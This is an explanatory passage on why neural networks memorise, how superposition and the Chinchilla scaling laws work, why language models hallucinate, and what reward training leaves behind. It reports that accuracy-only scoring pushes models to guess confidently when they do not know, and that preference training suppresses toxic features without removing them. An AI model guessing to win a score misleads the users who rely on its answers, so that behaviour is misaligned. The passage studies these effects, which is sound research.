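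The same comparison shows how much a training image raises the accuracy on a given test image. Researchers searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised the accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
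| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on just one training image, as the theory predicts. MNIST has few such cases because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained again. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 affected test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images with a memorisation value of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random 32%. The memorised images, which include atypical and mislabelled ones, therefore contributed more to accuracy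 than average images did.

Part of this effect comes from how people collected the images. In pairs with an influence above 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed similar objects in separate photographs.

The experiment shows that memorising helps on two standard datasets. The claim that memorising is *necessary* depends on Feldman's assumption that the learner cannot work out the rare labels from the rest of the data. A learner that generalises better would need to memorise less. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is also unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. Feldman points to privacy methods, which limit the effect of any single example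 on the network. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a network trained with one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same kind of network trained without it. Privacy methods also disturb training in other ways, so the gap only roughly measures what memorising contributes. Memorising may also help with more than close look-alikes. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) presents evidence that networks can combine memorised rare features in new ways.

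### More features than dimensions

A network can also be too small for its data. Each layer passes on a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer of width m has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more than m features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

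The smallest example has one dimension and two features, f₁ and f₂, each of which is usually zero and occasionally positive. The layer stores h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer reads h as the value of f₁ when h is positive, and −h as the value of f₂ when h is negative. When f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0, both readings are correct. When both are 1, h is zero and both features seem to be absent. If each feature is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active in one input out of 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the readings become nearly perfect as the two features get rarer, whereas a purely linear reading misses at least half of the variation in each. Superposition thus lets a small network handle many rare features, but they interfere when they occur together.

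Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how this interference changes as a network gets wider. Their toy model squeezes n feature values into m numbers and then tries to restore them:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, each row of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, summed over all features. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues drew fresh examples at every step and trained until the loss levelled off, so finite data played little part. They also adjusted weight decay, which shrinks or enlarges the weights during training, to control how much the features overlapped.

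With little overlap, the network stores the most frequent features almost exactly and drops the others, so its loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the dropped features. If the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss does not follow a power law.

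With strong overlap, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference. This loss falls as 1/m, where m is the network's width. The squared overlaps between a direction of length 1 and any m directions at right angles to one another add up to 1, so their average is 1/m. The loss depends on the square of the interference, so doubling the width halves the loss. In the simulations, this held for several quite different patterns of feature frequency. The loss fell faster than 1/m only when the frequencies fell off very steeply. Liu and colleagues offer a formula for that case, which they observed but did not derive.

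They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in the last weight matrix, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token. The average squared overlap also fell roughly as 1/m in these models. They fitted the loss with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^k and found k to be 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

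An exponent near 1 supports the theory but doesn't prove it. Shi and colleagues object that the measurements cover only the last matrix and that treating tokens as features is a modelling choice. They propose testing whether the measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies change. Other mechanisms can also produce a loss proportional to 1/m. For instance, if many parts of a network estimate the same thing with independent random errors, the variance of their average is inversely proportional to the number of parts. Liu and colleagues discuss that explanation and consider it relevant mainly to networks that, unlike language models, have more parameters than they need. They also acknowledge that a language model must process its features as well as store them, so part of the loss should depend on its depth.

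### The price of a lower loss

Practitioners don't need to know the mechanism to predict the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to limited size, which corresponds to the approximation error. The third combines estimation and optimisation error, because in these runs more data also meant more updates. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

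Halving the size term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)), and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data (2^(1/0.28)). Training computation grows roughly with N × D, so halving both terms takes about 91 times as much computation.

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a plot in the original paper and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The two versions of the formula give the following figures for Chinchilla's own size and data.

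| | Original fit | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Parameters needed to halve the size term | 7.7 times | 7.3 times |
| Data needed to halve the data term | 12 times | 6.6 times |

The two versions nearly agree on the size term, and the exponent of 0.35 ± 0.02 that Liu and colleagues use for Chinchilla matches the re-estimate. It also fits their results for width. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as the width to the power 2.52, so doubling the width multiplied the number of parameters by about 5.7. If doubling the width exactly halved the size term, the exponent a would be 1/2.52, or about 0.40.

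The original fit and the re-estimate differ on how much of the loss more data could remove, and therefore on E. The original fit implies that halving the terms for model size and data would lower Chinchilla's loss to 1.813. The re-estimate implies that no model of this kind could get below 1.817, however large it was and however much data it had. The difference of 0.004 is well within the margin of error, but it leaves two fits to the same experiments with different answers on whether a loss of 1.813 is possible.

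E is therefore not a proven floor. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor. Such a floor exists, but nobody has measured it directly. E is the value that a particular formula approaches far outside the range of the experiments. It also includes any loss that doesn't change with model size or data, such as loss from a weakness shared by all the models tested. In Liu and colleagues' fits, the constant differed between model families as well as between test texts. The uncertainty of the language alone wouldn't explain the difference between families, although differences in how they split text into tokens may explain part of it. Error can also level off on a task with no irreducible error, as it did for Rosenfeld's student networks.

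### How task error can fall faster

Even if the loss could not fall below some positive value, that would not mean the model had to make mistakes. Suppose that people answer "What is two plus two?" with "4" half of the time and with "four" the other half. The best possible predictor gives each a probability of one half, so its loss on that token is ln 2, or about 0.693, even though both answers are correct.

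Mathematics problems with a definite solution are like this, and error rates on them have fallen much faster than the loss formula might suggest. When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the 43 problems in the corrected edition, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The model later solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

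The corrections explain only part of this. If errors were as common in Tier 4 as in the whole collection, and the best model of 2025 had been right on every faulty problem, its score would still have been below 50%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the models. The Chinchilla law describes only pretraining at a given size and amount of data, so it does not cover all the ways models improve. Developers have also changed the architecture and the data, let models compute for longer before they answer, and added training on rewards after pretraining, which has its own limits.

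Even a perfect score on 43 problems, though, would be compatible with an error rate of about 7% on new problems of the same kind, by the 3/n rule for tests with no errors.

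## Why language models give wrong answers some probability

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The drawn tokens can form a false statement. Pretraining doesn't remove this possibility, because a model that gave no probability to unexpected tokens would have a higher loss.

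### Hedging against surprises

A language model turns its raw scores for the tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score of j) over all tokens j)

Because e raised to any finite power is positive, no token gets a probability of exactly zero. If a token's score is 20 below the top score, its probability is about two billionths of the top token's. The loss on the token that actually comes next is −ln of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If a model gave a token zero probability and that token then occurred even once, the average loss over the whole text would be infinite.

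Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 places in a text the next token is the one the model expects, and in the remaining place it is one of 10,000 others, such as a rare surname. Nothing in the text indicates where the surprise will come or which token it will be. The model gives the 10,000 tokens a total probability of h, in equal shares, and the expected token 1 − h. Its total loss over the 1,000 places is

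−999 ln(1 − h) − ln(h / 10,000)

| Probability h kept for surprises | Loss on the 999 expected tokens | Loss on the surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.000001 | 0.00 | 23.03 | 23.03 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 16.12 | 17.12 |
| 0.01 | 10.04 | 13.82 | 23.86 |

Raising h from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 1.0 to the loss on the expected tokens and takes 6.9 off the loss on the surprise. The loss is lowest when h equals the frequency of surprises. A model trained this way will therefore write surprising tokens as often as people do, but it will draw them at random from the 10,000. These tokens will almost never belong in the text the way a rare surname written by a person does. A 500-token text has a 39% chance of containing at least one of them.

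Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a small amount of a nearly uniform one. They suggest that the usual practice of training on each text only once makes models spread probability more widely, because every update then uses text that is new to the model. They also showed that a single stray word can spoil everything after it, using a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. The model wrote coherent text about drone controllers, but with a uniform distribution mixed in, it soon produced strings of unrelated words, because after the first stray word it was continuing phrases that had never occurred in its training data.

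### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation removes part of this spread. The sampling program sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, scales up the rest so that they add up to one, and draws the next token from those that remain. In the example above, each stray token has a probability of one in ten million, so even a very low threshold removes them all, but it also removes the rare surname in the one place where it would be correct.

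Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both can drop good continuations. After the words "My name", the older model GPT-2 gave "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 dropped "was", which also fits. After "The", thousands of words are possible, and a small fixed k drops most of them.

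Hewitt and colleagues proposed a method that drops a token only if its probability is below both of two thresholds. The first is a fixed number ε, for example 0.0009. The second is √ε × e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads. If 10,000 tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0001, which is below ε. But e^(−H) is then also 0.0001, so the second threshold is 0.000003 and the method keeps every token. Human judges found long documents generated this way more plausible than those from earlier methods.

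However, truncation cannot remove a false statement made of likely tokens. Suppose the training data do not mention a person's birthday. After "She was born on", a model might give "September" a probability of one in twelve and then "10" a probability of one in thirty, both far above any sensible threshold. Always choosing the most likely token doesn't help either, because the resulting date is still wrong in about 364 cases out of 365.

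### From classification to false statements

A language model's plausible but false statements are commonly called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that any model that gives every text a positive probability must sometimes hallucinate, so what matters is how often. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive a lower limit on that rate by comparing generating text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

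In a small example, the only plausible texts are statements of the form "X was born on date D", for 1,000 people and 365 dates. Of these 365,000 statements, 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors. In the theorem, V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The training distribution contains only valid statements, and each person appears equally often. A random sample of about 1,600 statements from it will leave out about 200 people.

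Suppose a model learns the 800 birthdays in its data and gives each correct statement a probability of 1/1,000, its true frequency. It spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all dates for the 200 people missing from the data, so each of those statements gets 1/365,000. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it writes is an error, which here is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

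The judging task is called "Is it valid?". Half of its test examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by accepting texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting the rest. The share of examples misclassified is err_iiv. In the small world, the threshold is 1/364,000. The 800 learned statements are well above it, and every statement about a missing person is rejected, including the true ones. The classifier therefore rejects 20% of the valid half and makes no other mistakes, so err_iiv is 10%.

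The theorem links the two rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often the training distribution produces them. In the small world both figures are 80%, so δ is zero. The bound is then 20% − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%, just below the actual 19.9%.

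The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately. The classifier wrongly accepts errors above the threshold. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it contributes at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts. Twice the contribution of these rejections to err_iiv equals the share of the training distribution below the threshold, since all training text is valid. The model generates texts below the threshold equally often, to within δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. Valid texts below the threshold therefore make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, and the rest of its output below the threshold must be errors.

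A model can avoid errors despite the bound if it is badly calibrated. A model that writes only the 800 birthdays it has learned makes no errors, but it writes texts above the threshold 100% of the time instead of 80%, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. This miscalibration greatly increases the logarithmic loss. Even a model that gives the missing people 1% of its probability, instead of 20%, has an average loss 0.43 higher on new text from the same distribution. Training for a lower loss therefore favours the model that gives them 20%, even though it makes twenty times as many false statements.

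Kalai and colleagues give a general reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities so that they sum to one. When the factor is one, the slope of the loss with respect to it has size δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This assumes that the network can make such a change by adjusting its parameters. The argument does not prove that any particular model has a small δ, though measurements on pretrained models have found related kinds of calibration.

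### Facts that appear once

Nobody can count the people missing from a real training set, but the Good–Turing estimate gives their share from the facts that appear exactly once. In the small world, about 20% of the 1,600 training statements concern a person who appears in no other statement, which matches the 20% of the distribution that is missing. Kalai and colleagues build this into a second bound for "arbitrary facts", where each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all others. The answer "I don't know" also counts as valid. With at least 99% probability,

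err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of examples. The key step in the proof is that nothing in the data bears on a question that the data never answer. One can therefore imagine drawing its correct answer after training has finished, and no algorithm can anticipate that draw.

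If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated base model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The exact guaranteed minimum is lower and depends on the amount of data. With δ = 0 and 364 wrong dates per person, it is 7.7% for a million examples, 18.0% for a hundred million and 18.9% for a billion.

The bound is nearly the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a learner that memorises every answer in its data, without using a neural network or gradient descent. For questions with no answer in that data, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. This learner is perfectly calibrated, and with a hundred million examples its error rate stays below 20.1%, again with at least 99%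 probability.

The bound therefore applies to any method that fits a distribution to a finite sample. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same work, stress that it doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time either. They mention two trivial models that never err if the training data has no errors. One always writes "I don't know" and the other repeats random training texts, so neither matches the distribution. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would not err either, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. In this argument, SGD is only one way to lower the loss, and another optimiser that reached the same loss would be under the same pressure to make errors.

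Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough either. A calibrated model gives such answers as often as the text does, and that frequency depends on what the writers knew. To avoid errors, the model would have to decline to answer exactly where its own training data have gaps. A model that did this would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would state fewer facts than people do, even if every confidence level it reported were accurate.

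The bound is close to zero for facts that recur or follow a rule. Most country capitals appear many times in the training data, and language models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from a poor model (approximation error). Their clearest example is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because it uses only the words "out of". If the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind" and both openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much data it has.

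### Scores that reward guessing

The theorem describes base models. Developers then train them further on chosen examples, preferences and rewards, which can teach them to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so guessing a birthday the model doesn't know earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Only one of the ten popular tests they surveyed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one might score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

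A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0, then a guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of

q − L(1 − q)

The expected score from guessing is positive only if the model's confidence q is above L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it, which they call an open rubric.

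The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. The older o4-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini is better by accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost one point, it would average −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When told in the question that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and answered 21.8% correctly, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right.

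The main experiment used the same questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. The program returned the first answer if they agreed and declined to answer otherwise. The table shows the results with and without this check. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores, which are rounded.

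| Model | Correct, without → with | Wrong, without → with | Score at a stated penalty of 1, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, 3 or 9, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped on its own. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.22 when the question included the penalty and 0.02 when it didn't. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

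The check also raised accuracy by one or two points when the question said that wrong answers carried no penalty. That comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad, but it does not measure how much such scores have shaped the training of commercial models. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a penalty in their questions. And no check of this kind can catch an error that the model makes both times, which is why 9% to 20% of the answers were still wrong.

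### Are false answers inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) tried to settle the matter with a proof about all possible models. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, they treat a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, and count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation. They number all the models in some class 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define the correct answer to question i as something that differs from the answers of models 0 to i. Model 0 is therefore wrong on every question, model 1 is wrong from question 1 onwards, and every model in the list is wrong on infinitely many questions. The same construction works against any single computable model, whatever its design or training data.

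The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers only to contradict the models. Nothing in it suggests that birthdays, court cases or arithmetic follow such a pattern, and it doesn't show how often the errors occur.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result and strengthen it by showing that a single set of correct answers can make every computable model err on infinitely many questions. They then show that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that users ask question number i with probability 1/2ⁱ, starting from i = 1. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth errs on infinitely many questions, but only about one in a million of the questions users ask is among them.

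In their main theorem, Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any correct answers and any distribution of questions, some learner can push the probability of error below any chosen level. The learner needs enough training questions with correct answers, drawn from the same distribution. In the proof, it memorises the answers to all questions up to a certain length. This can require an impractical amount of data, since there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters over an alphabet of 27. They acknowledge this and show that, without further assumptions about language, hardly any learner could manage with less. The theorem refutes the practical reading of the diagonal argument, but it doesn't provide a practical way to build a reliable model.

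Three of the four researchers behind the birthday bound worked at OpenAI, whose page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because models can decline to answer when uncertain. The page also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable. The two claims are compatible if declining is not an error. A program that looks up answers in a verified table and otherwise says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, though it may be of little use. It is harder to build a useful system that declines on the right questions, and the negative scores at high penalties show that the four models in the experiment could not yet do this well.

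Another line of theory studies what is possible when a system can choose what to say. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, "language generation in the limit", an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. At each step the opponent reveals one string from that language, and the algorithm must respond with a valid string that the opponent has not yet shown. If the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. The collection of all languages that a computer program can recognise is countable.

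Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied algorithms that may keep making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. An algorithm that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but after a million steps it has made only 20, and the share of wrong steps tends to zero. They proved that for some uncountable collections, an algorithm can make this share tend to zero, but none can eventually stop making errors. For every rate above zero, up to 100%, there is also a collection on which that is the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve. On the worst collections, an opponent can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

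In this setting, the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve depends on how rich the set of possible languages is. The results don't predict the error rates of real models, because the algorithm has unlimited time, may make any finite number of errors before it settles down, and never has to answer a particular question. Not having to answer a particular question is similar to being allowed to decline, and this explains much of the contrast with Xu and colleagues, whose models must answer everything. Together, the proofs do not establish a positive minimum rate of false answers for a system that can decline. How much such a system can answer before it begins to make errors has to be measured.

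### Current rates of false answers

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of about 6,000 questions, in November 2025. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus declined questions. This leaves out correct answers, so a model that is right on 90% of the questions, wrong on 9% and declines 1% has a hallucination rate of 90%.

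Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. In April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index with 33. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44. When the benchmark launched, only four of 40 models had scored above zero and the best had reached 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported.

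MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. A model that small is very unlikely to answer more questions correctly than the leading models, so it probably declined to answer most of them. A low hallucination rate is much more useful if the model also answers a large share of the questions correctly.

A newer result suggests that both are possible. In November, Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that an unreleased Google model had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate still has its original definition, the model was wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions, about a tenth of Claude Fable 5.1's share. But this result comes from a single news report, and the benchmark has been revised, so the two figures may not be strictly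 comparable.

Longer answers leave more room for error. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, uses 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. On the research questions, search lowered the rate of reference errors, such as citing a source that doesn't exist, from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims not supported by the cited source fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search can supply a fact that was missing from the training data, but the model can still misreport what it finds. More recent models may do better, as they have on AA-Omniscience.

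## What later training on rewards leaves behind

Post-training is the further training that developers give a base model before release. In one form, reward training, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a grader gives each one a numerical reward. An update then makes answers with high rewards more likely and the others less likely. The grader may be a program that checks the final result or a second model that imitates human judgements.

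Training on rewards can make an unwanted answer thousands or millions of times rarer, but it rarely brings the probability to zero. One reason is that the objective often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Another is that training corrects only the answers the model happens to write.

### What the penalty preserves

A model trained for reward alone can drift into strange text that the grader happens to score highly. The penalty discourages this. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, q(y) the new model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training then maximises

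Σ q(y)·r(y) − β · Σ q(y)·ln(q(y)/p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. The penalty weight β sets how strongly this difference is penalized.

The slope of this objective with respect to q(y) is r(y) − β·ln(q(y)/p(y)) − β. If the slope were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the total. At the maximum, the slope must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for q(y) gives

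q(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating on evidence, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that no other distribution does as well.

Suppose the base model gives an unwanted answer with probability 0.001, the grader gives this answer a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1, and the penalty weight is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the unwanted answer by e^(−1/0.1), or about 0.000045. Its probability falls to about 4.5 in 100 million, which still means about 45 failures in a billion requests. The result depends heavily on the penalty weight.

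| Penalty weight β | Factor applied to the odds | Probability of the unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 1 in 22 million |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 1 in 500 billion |

When the penalty weight is positive and the rewards are finite, the probability reaches zero only if it was already zero in the base model, which can't happen because softmax gives every output a positive probability.

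The factor is the same for every prompt with the same reward gap, so the prompts on which the base model was most likely to fail are still the most likely to fail after training. If some unusual wording makes the base model give the unwanted answer 99.9% of the time, the model will still give that answer 4.3% of the time after the same training at a penalty weight of 0.1.

The formula describes the best solution, which training may not reach. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the formula assumes a model flexible enough to represent any distribution over answers. The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. Several large reward-training runs have used no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best solution gives the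 unwanted answer a probability of zero, so that answer remains only if training doesn't reach the best solution.

### Failures that never come up

The grader scores only the answers that the model writes. If a failure doesn't appear among them, nothing in the update corrects it directly.

Suppose the unwanted answer has become as rare as 4.5 in 100 million, and training draws another million answers to the same prompt. The expected number of failures is 0.045, and there is a 96% chance of none. Training would have to draw 22 million answers to expect one failure. When the failure still had a probability of 0.001, a million answers would have contained about a thousand failures.

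The correction therefore weakens as the unwanted answer becomes rarer, much as the gradient did for the tank classifier. In the simplest case, a single score controls the probability q of the unwanted answer, and there is no penalty. When q is small, the average gradient on that score is close to q times the reward gap. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, each update adds about 0.1 to 1/q, so going from one failure in a thousand to one in 22 million would take about 220 million updates. Practical optimisers rescale their steps, so the actual number would differ, but rescaling doesn't help when the samples contain no failures.

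Some training methods discard rare failures even sooner. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 answers to each mathematics problem and compared each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A failure with a probability of 0.001 is absent from 98.4% of groups of 16 answers. They also permanently dropped any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time. This raised the average score that training could reach, because more computation went to problems the model could still learn from. But it also ended direct correction on problems that the model might still get wrong up to one time in ten.

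A failure can become rarer without ever appearing in the samples, because all answers depend on the same parameters. A model that learns to refuse common requests for poison recipes will probably also refuse many unusual ones if it represents them in a similar way. How far such learning spreads has to be determined by experiment.

### Suppressed but still stored

An early study of a small model found that the effects of preference training carried over to new prompts, but the unwanted features stayed in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-medium, a version of the 2019 model GPT-2, to write less toxic text. They used a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It relies on the formula above but learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate grader. These pairs can include failures that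 the model would seldom write on its own.

Lee and colleagues created 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, using a classifier to steer the model into writing the toxic ones. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. They then tested the model on 1,199 prompts from another collection, chosen because they provoke extremely toxic text. The average toxicity score from an automated tool fell from 0.453 to 0.208, so the training carried over to new prompts but removed only about half of the toxicity.

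To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at units that make toxic words more likely when active. The weights of these units had barely changed, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had combined to shift the network's internal numbers so that the units became active less often. When the researchers multiplied the weights that trigger seven of these units by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value, with no loss of fluency.

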